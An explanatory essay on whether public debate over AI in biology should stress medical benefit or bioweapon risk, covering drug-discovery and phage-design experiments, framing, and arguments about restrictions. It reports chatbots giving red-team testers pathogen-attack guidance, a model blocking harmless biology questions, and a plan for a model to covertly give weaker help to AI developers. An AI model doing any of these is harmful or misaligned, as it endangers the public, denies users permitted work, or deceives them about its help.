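# Medical Benefit and Catastrophic Risk in the Public Debate over AI in Biology

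## What AI does in biology and medicine, and why it alarms people

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, laboratories use it to find drugs and design proteins, and patients ask chatbots about their symptoms. Some of these systems might also help a person make a biological weapon, meaning a disease-causing organism or a toxin released to do harm. Since about 2023, scientists, AI companies, governments and journalists have argued over whether public debate should put the benefits or the danger first. Some hold that alarm about engineered pandemics harms patients through slower research, tighter rules and blocked tools. Others think those harms are worth accepting, because one successful attack could kill more people than any delay in drug discovery would.

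### Three kinds of AI

A good deal of the argument goes astray at the word "AI", which here covers at least three technologies.

Clinical AI helps with the care of individual patients. It takes a scan, a tissue slide or a set of test results and produces a label or score, which might indicate that a retina shows diabetic damage or that a mammogram needs a second look. Its dangers are mostly those of a faulty medical device. Axios' *Medical AI's weaponization*, a May 2023 news article, listed several, including misleading results from unrepresentative data, breaches of privacy, and bias that widens existing gaps in care.

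Biological AI models learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences, and they predict the properties of biological molecules or design new ones. AlphaFold, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. AlphaMissense estimates what a genetic mutation is likely to do, and RFdiffusion designs new proteins with a shape or function the user specifies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites AlphaProteo, a model whose designed proteins bound their targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than those from earlier methods.

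General-purpose models are the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields, including biology. A patient may ask one what a blood test result means, and a scientist may use one to summarise papers, write code or work out why an experiment failed.

People worry that both general-purpose and biological AI models could help someone make a bioweapon, but for different reasons. A general-purpose model might give someone of modest skill the help of an expert. Wheeler (2025), in *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, calls this a "de-skilling effect", which might let small groups do what only states and specialised institutions once could. A biological model might help create something new, such as a toxin or a pathogen that existing tests and treatments would miss, and the people best placed to use it already have skill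 and money. People disagree about how much either kind of model adds to what a person could do with the internet alone, and controlled studies of this "uplift" have given mixed results.

The distinction between the two is also becoming less clear, because a general-purpose model can now plan research and run specialised software to carry it out. Chan and colleagues describe one such system, CRISPR-GPT, which junior researchers used to edit genes successfully. They also report that Claude designed new protein binders on its own, and that laboratory tests then confirmed the designs.

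Clinical AI has almost no part in the risk of an engineered pandemic, because software that grades retinal scans cannot design a virus. Yet the 2023 Axios article opened by contrasting faster cancer diagnosis with "another pandemic at the hands of a relatively low-skilled programmer", as if the same system could produce both. A limit on biological models would not affect software that reads mammograms, so the lives saved by that software are no argument for giving everyone a model that writes genomes.

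### Dual use in two examples

Knowledge or a tool is "dual use" when it can be used to help or to harm. Most laboratory biology is dual use to some degree, because the materials and skills for studying a pathogen overlap with those for misusing one. Two cases have become the usual examples of the problem in AI.

The older of them comes from drug discovery. Animal and laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so drug developers want to know early whether a candidate molecule will damage the heart or the liver. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a review of the field, describes models that predict such damage from a molecule's structure. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug-discovery company reported that they had reversed the scoring of one of their own models, so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours the model proposed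 some 40,000 molecules, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that it predicted to be even more toxic.

Nobody made the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a tool built for therapy, but left open whether the particular molecules were poisonous. Retellings have been looser. A 2023 Axios article said the researchers "proved they could create 40,000 new chemical weapons compounds", but they had only a list of predictions, not all of them new. Lalitha Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher at Cambridge, raises a further doubt about the list's practical use, since plenty of toxins are already well known and the model did not account for matters such as whether a compound would be stable. The example also comes from chemistry, and a toxin does not spread from person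 to person, so it is little guide to the risk of pandemics, which are what most of the alarm is about.

The second case is closer to that fear. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria but not people, animals or plants. Doctors can use them to treat bacterial infections, and interest in them has grown as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. A team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, used two biological models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete phage genomes based on ΦX174, a much-studied phage with only 11 genes. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Science* on 6 August 2026 and reported the results. The models produced thousands of candidates. The team built 285 of them, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage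 genomes in the lab* (2026), and 16 worked. A mixture of the designed phages quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, which a comparable mixture of natural phages could not do.

Both the hope and the fear go well beyond what this experiment showed. The bacterium was a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, resistant to a phage, not to antibiotics, and no patient was involved. As for the risk, the designed viruses can infect only *E. coli* and are more than 90 percent similar to known phages, as Pappas points out in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses*. The developers had also kept viruses that infect humans out of the models' training data. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which anyone had used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown in the laboratory that it worked.

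Scientists who commented in August 2026 mostly accepted the result but disagreed about how far it was from something dangerous. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, wrote the commentary that *Science* printed beside the paper. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* quotes them as calling the finding promising, but saying that no governance yet exists to steer the new ability safely and that nobody should use such methods to generate genomes of pathogens that infect humans, animals or plants. They also want a law requiring sellers of made-to-order DNA to screen orders, which many already do voluntarily.

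Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that he thought the risk was lower than with language models, because someone has to test the designed genomes in the laboratory one by one and most fail. In the same collection of comments, *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*, the microbiologist Víctor de Lorenzo wrote that if the method is ever extended to viruses that infect human cells, it could produce viruses that attack tumours, but also viruses that target certain tissues or even population groups.

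Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, accepts that there are many obstacles. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*, he asks how likely it is that nobody will overcome them in five years, given how many people now work on these things. Jha has a stake in the answer because he has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats. Brian Hie, who leads the Stanford team and created Evo 2, also has a stake, and he argues for giving the model away.

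### How a frame works

The same experiment can be told as a hopeful story or a frightening one without any false statements. Communication researchers call this framing. Many of them still use the definition from Entman (1993), *Framing*, in which a writer frames a subject by selecting certain sides of it and making them more salient, or easier to notice, understand and remember. A full frame defines a problem, names its causes, makes a moral judgement and suggests remedies. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors, and commended American support for the other side.

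Wording alone can have a large effect on people's choices. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The cautious programme was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by 22 percent when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths, which is the same outcome.

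A catastrophic-risk framing presents AI in biology primarily as a possible cause of mass death, so policy starts from preventing the worst case. Two accounts of the phage paper show the difference this framing makes. They appeared in the same month and share a photograph and some quotations. Stanford University's own account is titled *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026). Kovac's article in *Scientific American* is titled *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, and its headline continues "and scientists are worried".

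| Part of the frame | Stanford University | Kovac |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Antibiotics are losing their power | The new viruses may endanger human health |
| Cause | Bacteria evolve resistance | Less careful people could adapt the models |
| Judgement | The benefits justify open release | The team took commendable care, but others may not |
| Remedy | Mixtures of designed phages, and a free model | New oversight by national and international bodies |

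Each account includes some of the other side's case. Stanford University's has a paragraph on safety near the end, and Kovac reports that drug-resistant infections kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States. The accounts differ in order, emphasis and what they omit. In Stanford's, the researchers "narrowed" nearly 300 phages to 16 exceptionally good ones, which presents a high failure rate as a choice among successes. Kovac writes of policies to keep the tool "under wraps" but does not mention that anyone can already download Evo 2.

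Many outlets put both frames into one headline. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Used A.I. to Design New Viruses* continued with the prospect of "a Boon for Medicine" and worry about harmful pathogens. But headlines don't show what the public thinks. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it has influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas to what they read.

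### How the catastrophe frame became prominent

People feared engineered disease long before AI, but the two subjects became linked in public debate in 2023. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots named candidate pandemic pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them in less than an hour. That October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, since revoked, which called for tests of whether AI made it easier to develop biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Wheeler explains that the order also set a lower computing-power threshold for reporting biological models than for other AI because of their dual-use potential. In November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, where biosecurity was a prominent topic.

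In March 2025, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine gave a more reserved assessment. They concluded, in Sundaram's summary, that existing or near-term AI tools could help design toxins and other single molecules but could not modify or create a pathogen. The Academies knew of no data that could be used to train a model to do so.

Two months later, in May 2025, the AI companies began to act on the opposite possibility. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established this. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took a similar precaution in July with its ChatGPT agent. These decisions were more credible because the firms had a commercial reason to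 play down the dangers of their products. But firms also have a commercial reason to publicize such dangers, since a warning that a model might help to build a weapon makes the model look capable.

The phage work first appeared in September 2025 as a preprint, before peer review. An OECD service that monitors AI incidents and hazards listed it at once. *AI Designs First Functioning Viruses Capable of Infecting Bacteria* (2025), the service's machine-written entry, which is not an official OECD view, noted that nobody had reported any harm and that the work was listed because of what it might plausibly lead to. By the time *Science* published the paper eleven months later, concern had grown. Press reports in 2026 had described users manipulating chatbots into explaining how to make biological weapons, and the largest AI companies had themselves pointed to the risk and called for more guardrails,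 according to Axios. In July, Google DeepMind had announced a programme to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Even so, Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Pappas that American lawmakers seemed to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before acting.

### What alarm might crowd out

Critics complain that concern about catastrophic risk comes at the expense of benefits to patients, whether through attention, money, rules or access. They often have different losses in mind, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

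Attention comes closest to what Entman described, since a frame that emphasizes one aspect of a subject obscures others. News space and officials' time are limited, but attention to risks may not reduce attention to benefits by an equal amount. The alarming reports of August 2026 also told many readers, perhaps for the first time, that phages might treat infections.

The claim about money is that governments and foundations pay for protection against engineered pandemics with funds that would otherwise go to medical research. Checking budgets could in principle settle this, but they are hard to interpret because a vaccine or diagnostic test developed for biodefence may also be useful in an ordinary hospital.

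Legislatures and regulators decide how permissive the rules are, and if frightened, they might tighten the rules on pathogen research or on medical AI that has nothing to do with pathogens. Tessa Alexanian, who works on biosecurity at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, told Pappas that policymakers worry about overregulation that would slow useful research.

Access to tools can shrink without any change in the law. A developer may keep a biological model to itself, remove certain data from it, or put a filter on a chatbot that blocks a doctor's harmless question along with a dangerous one, as happened when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked biology questions. These restrictions burden identifiable people, and the refusals can be counted.

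Public trust is the hardest of the five to observe. The claim is that people who repeatedly hear about AI and bioweapons will come to distrust AI in medicine generally, and that a patient may then refuse a scan reading or a drug that would have helped. For that to happen, fear would have to spread from the biological and general-purpose models that raise bioweapon concerns to clinical software, which does not raise them.

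## The case that alarm crowds out medical benefit

Critics can join these complaints into one argument against catastrophic-risk framing. At its strongest it runs as follows:

1. AI in biology will bring large medical benefits, and soon.
2. The danger it adds is small, or at least nobody has shown otherwise.
3. Alarm about the danger leads governments and companies to restrict the technology, and draws effort away from securing the benefits.
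4. The restrictions fall mainly on doctors, researchers and patients, who far outnumber would-be attackers.
5. So the burden of proof lies on the people who raise the alarm.

Few people make all five claims. An anonymous biologist comes closest in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest essay on Cremieux's blog from June 2026. Readers cannot check the biologist's training or employer. Mechanize, which sponsored the essay, sells AI laboratories environments for training coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in rapid AI development. The biologist also quotes two of Mechanize's essays with approval. Other critics make two or three of the claims, and several of them also want safeguards against bioweapons.

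### Large benefits, but how soon?

The critics agree with Anthropic, the company they criticise most, about the size of the benefits. The biologist was answering *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who predicts that AI's biggest humanitarian benefits will probably come from biomedicine. He foresees new classes of therapy and drugs for diseases that no one has ever treated successfully. A drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European approval process, and he fears that a surge of new candidates will overwhelm it. He therefore wants regulators to decide now what would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and parts of clinical trials. In medicine, he worries more that regulators will be too slow than that they will miss dangers. Yet he also wants the government to be able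 to block dangerous AI models, so someone can believe firmly in the benefits and still reject the rest of the critics' argument.

There is some support for the claim that the benefits have begun. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, which also discusses the risks, credits AI with shortening drug development by improving candidate selection, toxicity screening and trial design.

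Still, the claim that the medical benefits will come soon is harder to defend than the claim that they will be large. Cremieux's guest, a biologist, believes that frontier models could save millions of lives but speaks of new therapies over the next several decades, because the biologist thinks slow laboratory work limits medicine more than a lack of intelligence does. If that is right, a chatbot that refuses biology questions for a few months delays few cures. Amodei expects much faster progress, so he has more reason than the biologist to regret such a delay.

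### A danger that nobody has proved

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the public evidence that AI could help someone carry out a biological attack and concluded that this evidence did not support the popular concern. Studies had found that people using a language model and the internet had no statistically significant advantage over people using the internet alone. Anthropic had reported a "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave too little detail for anyone to judge it. Biological AI models were still brittle. Getting information is also only an early step, since an attacker must then make, test and spread an agent. Four of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere's research arm or for Mistral, AI developers with an interest in what governments require them to test.

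The review did not rule out danger from later models, and it called for better studies of the risk. Confident forecasts have fared poorly since then. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 experts in biology and biosecurity expected AI to match top virology teams at troubleshooting only after 2030, but tests then found that it already had. In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities available nowhere else.

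Anyone defending the premise now should claim only that the danger is unproven, not that it is small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI's risks, supports this weaker claim. It describes substantial uncertainty about how much AI's abilities change the real risk, partly because weapons are physically hard to produce and uplift studies are hard to run.

Walsh and Gronvall (2025) approached 84 people for *Virologist Opinions* and interviewed 21 of them between May and July 2024. They analysed 20 of the interviews, 19 of them with academic virologists. They asked about the benefits and risks of AI in virology, whether any experiments should be off limits even on a computer, who should help write policy, and what evidence would show that an AI tool had a given capability.

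Most interviewees thought the benefits and the risks both lay in the future. Many doubted that AI could design more dangerous pathogens, since nature is already best at this and scientists cannot do it routinely. Some could not see why an attacker would bother with AI when biology already offers deadly options. Almost all opposed a list of forbidden computer experiments, though a few thought researchers working on certain pathogens should expect no privacy. Others said some experiments made sense only where access was restricted. The interviewees overwhelmingly wanted experts in virology and AI to help draft policy instead of commenting on it afterwards.

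That is useful evidence of what one profession thought in mid-2024, but not of how dangerous AI is now. Fifty-four of the people approached never replied. The interviewees worked mainly at American universities, most did not use AI routinely in their research, and many expected to change their minds. Tighter rules would also apply to virologists themselves. And because the interviewees doubted the near-term benefits as well as the near-term risks, their views count against the argument's premise that large benefits will arrive soon.

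Cremieux's guest, a biologist, complains that outsiders cannot inspect the companies' own evidence. Anthropic publishes scores from tests of virology tasks, RNA design and the evasion of DNA synthesis screening, but the biologist could not find the input data, the settings or the model's answers. The biologist instead examined BioMysteryBench, a bioinformatics test that Anthropic lets outsiders see, and reported several errors after about an hour. One question asks which human organ a dataset comes from, although the genes appear to be a mouse's. Another gives the wrong official species name for a norovirus.

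The biologist admits that some of these criticisms may be mistaken, and errors in a bioinformatics test are weak evidence about the quality of separate biosecurity tests. Companies also have good reason to keep some details secret, because detailed questions and answers about dangerous pathogens could help an attacker. But outside experts could examine the tests in private. Amodei himself has proposed requiring qualified third parties to test the largest models for biological and other severe risks, which would partly address the complaint.

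### What alarm displaces

Alarm harms patients only if it changes what governments, funders or companies do. In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, a three-page 2025 article in *Trends in Biotechnology*, Lu and Lewis argue that alarm can distort policy before anyone bans anything. Officials who think of biological AI as "dual-use" tend to weigh total risks against total benefits, then try to limit the worst risks while preserving as much of the benefit as possible. This approach judges a policy by how little damage it does, so officials don't have to ask which benefits the market will fail to deliver by itself.

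Lu and Lewis, both of Harvard Medical School, want governments to ask that question and spend money on the answers. Their main examples are new antibiotics and treatments for ultra-rare diseases, where companies may have too little incentive to invest. They also favour national projects as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, such as a proposal to collect and sequence life across America's public lands and train models on the data. Governments would pay to train people in both biology and computer science, and would monitor the use of biological AI for benefits they could speed up. Shared tests for dangerous capabilities would spare developers some of the work of devising their own.

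Lu and Lewis do not argue against safeguards. They write that protecting biosecurity requires hard choices, list chatbot refusals among the ways to reduce risk, and suggest that governments could make the shared tests compulsory. They assert that the benefits are large and that a preoccupation with risk diverts effort from them, but not that the danger is small or that people who worry about it bear the burden of proof.

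The weak point in their article is the lack of budget figures to show that concern about weapons has displaced money for antibiotics or anything else. They also use alarming language themselves when they describe the 2022 drug-discovery experiment as the discovery of over 40,000 molecules more toxic than known chemical agents, though it produced only predictions.

Cremieux's guest, a biologist, fears that a company that compares its product to nuclear weapons and asks to be regulated may get far more regulation than it wanted. The biologist asks readers to imagine a law that imposes Fable 5's original biology filters on every new model. When the essay appeared, the US government had just ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5, though apparently over cybersecurity rather than biology. Many of the virologists whom Walsh and Gronvall interviewed said that politicised fear during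 the COVID-19 pandemic had led to calls for overly broad restrictions on their own and others' work.

Biological models, however, still face very little restriction after three years of prominent warnings. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no legally binding requirements to reduce the misuse of such models existed in universities or companies. They cite a survey of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5 percent had any safeguards.

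Hanke and colleagues want more, but their proposal partly addresses the critics' worry. Reviewers would weigh a model's risks and benefits before its developers trained it, but only if the model was likely to have dangerous capabilities or to learn from sensitive pathogen data. Hanke and colleagues say that most existing biological models pose no substantial risk and that reviews should not delay models like these. Lu and Lewis could reply that reviewers would consider benefits only to weigh them against risks, and that a review board does not fund the development of antibiotics.

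### Who pays for the restrictions

AI companies themselves imposed most of the restrictions that people have run into, and critics can quote Anthropic in their support. The company released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had known this would frustrate legitimate users but had gone ahead because misuse could be catastrophic. By then it had relaxed the filter for everyday health and educational questions, but it said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

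Anthropic illustrates the overlap between good and bad uses with captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Biological models also have both kinds of use. Most have open weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that this makes it difficult to restrict harmful uses without hampering legitimate research.

The critics are probably right that safeguards mostly burden legitimate users, but that does not show that a safeguard is a bad one. A filter that blocks ten thousand students and one competent attacker may still be worth having.

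The critics' argument also depends on the claim that restrictions would not stop an attacker. Cremieux's guest says in passing that, because Chinese models exist, regulation would delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year. If so, honest researchers could use the same models and would not be delayed for long either, which means both the benefit and the harm of restrictions would be smaller.

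### Whether companies profit from fear

Some critics think AI companies accept these drawbacks because fear helps their business. Fear makes their products look capable, and it may lead to expensive safety rules that keep smaller rivals out of the market.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", an attempt to use regulation to gain an advantage over rivals (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

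Amodei has since proposed tests that would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power. Anthropic would be subject to them and most start-ups would not, but a start-up that grew past the threshold would face costs that Anthropic had learned to manage long before.

Anthropic's sincerity does not fully answer the charge. The technology newsletter Newcomer grants that regulation often helps established firms, but says Anthropic has worried about AI for too long to dismiss its concern as a pose. Ben Thompson agrees that the company believes what it says, and that is why he is uneasy. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, he observes that the company's safety policies keep turning out to be good for business. For example, Anthropic cited safety when it began keeping all Fable users' data for 30 days, and such data would be valuable for training later models. The company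 said it would not train on the data, but Thompson doubts that this will last.

Thompson's most telling example is a restriction on AI developers. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it announced that the model would covertly give weaker help to people building frontier language models, to avoid speeding up developers who might have poorer safeguards. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it backed down (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). "We made the wrong tradeoff", it said in a statement to Wired (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic kept the limits but made them visible to the user. The episode is good evidence that a safety policy can handicap competitors, but it has nothing to do with biology.

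The biology filters are harder to explain as a commercial ploy, because drug developers will pay little for a model they cannot use. Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that refusals of harmless questions were hurting Anthropic's own users.

Other policies that Anthropic defends on principle have also put sales at risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes the company's warning to investors that customers may delay or forgo purchases because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to make its models available for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes a weak third quarter partly to Fable's data-retention rules. But he also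 mentions unpopular models and a strong rival from OpenAI, and by his figures revenue still grew 45 percent in three months.

None of these accounts estimates what the biology filters alone cost Anthropic, but they suggest that its caution has lost it some business. That counts against the idea that its warnings are only marketing. Neither lost business nor a profit motive shows whether the warnings are true.

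### Who has to prove what

Distrust of the companies is one reason to demand proof from them, and Cremieux's guest, a biologist, gives a more general one. All technology is dual-use, the guest argues, so anyone who wants strong regulation must show that this technology has an unusually bad balance of harm to benefit, not just that someone could misuse a model. The guest adds that companies generally build what customers want, unlike the governments that built nuclear weapons to kill people, so the starting assumption should be that companies' products do not need rules in advance.

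The biologist finds the usual comparison with aviation and drug regulation unconvincing, because people remember the rules that lasted and forget others, such as the United States' former control of cryptography as a munition. The biologist also thinks technology advances gradually, which leaves time to respond when real evidence appears.

Amodei once acted on a similar principle. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so Anthropic came to favour laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. He now thinks the risks are clearly here and binding rules should follow. However, his main evidence comes from cybersecurity, and in June 2026 he wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow", which is a forecast by the biologist's standard. Anthropic made a stronger statement about Fable 5 in August,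 but it rests on the company's own assessments and so does not resolve the complaint about inspection.

The main objection to this standard of proof is that it suits harms people can correct, such as a faulty drug that a company can withdraw. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread or a biological model that thousands of people have downloaded. If only an attack counts as proof, people would have to wait for one before acting.

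Jaspreet Pannu, a co-author of the paper by Hanke and colleagues, makes this case in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Pannu says people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI would be able to do, so it is worth trying to prevent the worst case even without knowing when it might happen. The 46 experts who expected to wait until after 2030 made this kind of mistake. Their error also weakens the biologist's reassurance about gradual progress, because people get little warning from a gradual change if they misjudge how far it has gone. AI developers have largely followed Pannu's reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes how they added safeguards to their most capable models as a precaution, despite incomplete evidence of real-world risk.

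A critic can answer that a patient who dies for lack of a drug can't be brought back either. The objection therefore depends on how likely an attack is and how many people it might kill, as well as on whether the harm could be reversed.

Evidence of the risk can exist without an attack, but some of it isn't public. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face is kept confidential to prevent misuse. Other evidence would be dangerous to produce. When Walsh and Gronvall asked virologists what would convince them that an AI model could design a new pathogen, everyone who addressed the question wanted at least some laboratory data. But the virologists also saw serious risks, and little if any benefit, in making a suspected pathogen just to test a model.

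## The case for putting catastrophe first

People who put catastrophe first accept that nobody can prove the danger in advance, and many do not think an attack is likely. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, published in The New York Times in April 2026, reported that most experts considered a major biological catastrophe improbable. But dozens of them told the newspaper that AI was one of several recent advances that had meaningfully raised the risk.

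Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a biologist by training, makes this case most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He writes that he would bet against an attack coming as soon as the means are widely available, but that over a few years, and across millions of people with access, he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with deaths possibly in the millions. He and others who share this view base their case on the permanence of the harm, the kind of person AI might equip, who would be harmed by a mistake, and what an attack would do to medical AI.

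### Delay and permanent loss

A drug discovered a year later still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, but nobody can undo an outbreak. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, while governments have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for whole populations. Amodei expects much of the damage to come before any response is possible. He wants investment in early detection, air purification and faster vaccines, but regards prevention as the main defence until these technologies improve.

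The possible harm also has no obvious upper limit. Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Existing enzymes might be unable to break them down, so in the worst case they could multiply unchecked and displace all other life. Scientists who warned about this in 2024 thought someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei stresses that the science is very uncertain and that only an AI far more capable than today's might speed up their creation.

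In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei gave another reason for talking more about risks than benefits, one that does not depend on the size of either. He wrote that market forces will deliver many of the benefits whatever he says, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. The claim about market forces is plausible for a profitable cancer drug, but less so for the new antibiotics and ultra-rare disease treatments that Lu and Lewis want governments to fund because companies may not.

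Patients die while they wait, which also weakens the contrast between delay and permanent loss. Cancer alone kills about ten million people a year. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Defenders of putting catastrophe first can argue that deaths from delaying a cure stop once the cure arrives, while a severe enough pandemic might leave no one alive to benefit from it. But this argument applies only to pandemics that threaten civilisation. If an attack would kill fifty thousand people, those deaths are no more final than the deaths caused by delay.

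### How much a worst case can justify

Amodei does not think the mere possibility of millions of deaths is enough to justify a restriction. That reasoning would also justify closing virology laboratories and reading everyone's chatbot conversations. He says that being willing to take any action, however extreme, leads to a backlash, and he admits that people who doubt the risks may be right. He wants simple rules that impose the least burden needed, and he would support much stronger ones only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes his warning that overreaction to bioterrorism could lead towards "an autocratic surveillance state".

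*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how AI might go wrong, points out that a measure against one disaster can also make another more likely. For example, restricting powerful models to a small group makes it harder for people acting alone to misuse them, but it also makes it easier for that group to abuse them.

Amodei's limits are sensible, but they do not follow from the size of the worst case. They require evidence that a danger is real as well as severe, which is roughly what his critics ask for. The two sides disagree about how much evidence is enough and who has to supply it.

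### Skill and motive

Mass killing requires both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks the two rarely occur in the same person. Someone who could release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a stable character and a career to lose, while people who want to kill strangers usually lack the training and discipline. Amodei fears that a capable chatbot could give such people the ability they lack by guiding them through a difficult process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps people fix their computers.

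Amodei borrows the idea from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned about 25 years earlier that new technologies would let individuals cause mass destruction. Skilled attackers have been rare. Amodei names Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. Neither attack used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks the attackers could not have made or obtained one.

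Sceptics point out that people with the skill to carry out a biological attack have seldom wanted to. Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, concludes that having the skill does not necessarily make people want to use it.

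Amodei can accept all of this, because he also thinks virologists are unlikely to commit murder. He worries about the much larger number of people without training, and the peaceful record of biology graduates is weak evidence of how those people would behave.

Amodei takes a different objection more seriously and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. Violent people may not want a biological weapon even if they could make one. It might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and does not suit the military-style fantasies of many killers. The work would also take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". He argues that motives change, that organised terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have spent a long time preparing, and that even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once".

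That phrase proves less than it seems to. One attempt is enough only if it succeeds. Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific training, but it killed far fewer people than it might have. The phrase also leaves out how often the motive appears, and a motive that appears once in ten years would justify very different restrictions from one that appears once in five hundred.

Experts also disagree about whom to fear. Most of the biosecurity specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. But in a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, respondents saw the lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states as AI's chief threat (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). If the biosecurity specialists are right, Amodei's argument is about the wrong people, because AI would mainly help those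 who already have both the skill and the motive.

### What the testers reported

In 2026, two scientists who test chatbots gave accounts that made the argument more concrete. An AI company had hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. He told The New York Times that one evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot explained how to make a well-known pathogen resist treatment and then described how to attack the public with it, including information he had not thought to ask for. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient.

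Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the newspaper some conversations with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Claude but withheld others he thought too dangerous to share. In 2023, he had asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen that could cause mass death, and a colleague took the unassembled components to a White House meeting to show what was possible. Esvelt wants AI companies to restrict more biological information to approved users. That might stop a loner, but Ivins, as a biodefence researcher, would probably have been approved.

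The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let anyone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. Google said its experts had found only public, harmless information in the Gemini chats that Esvelt supplied, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests.

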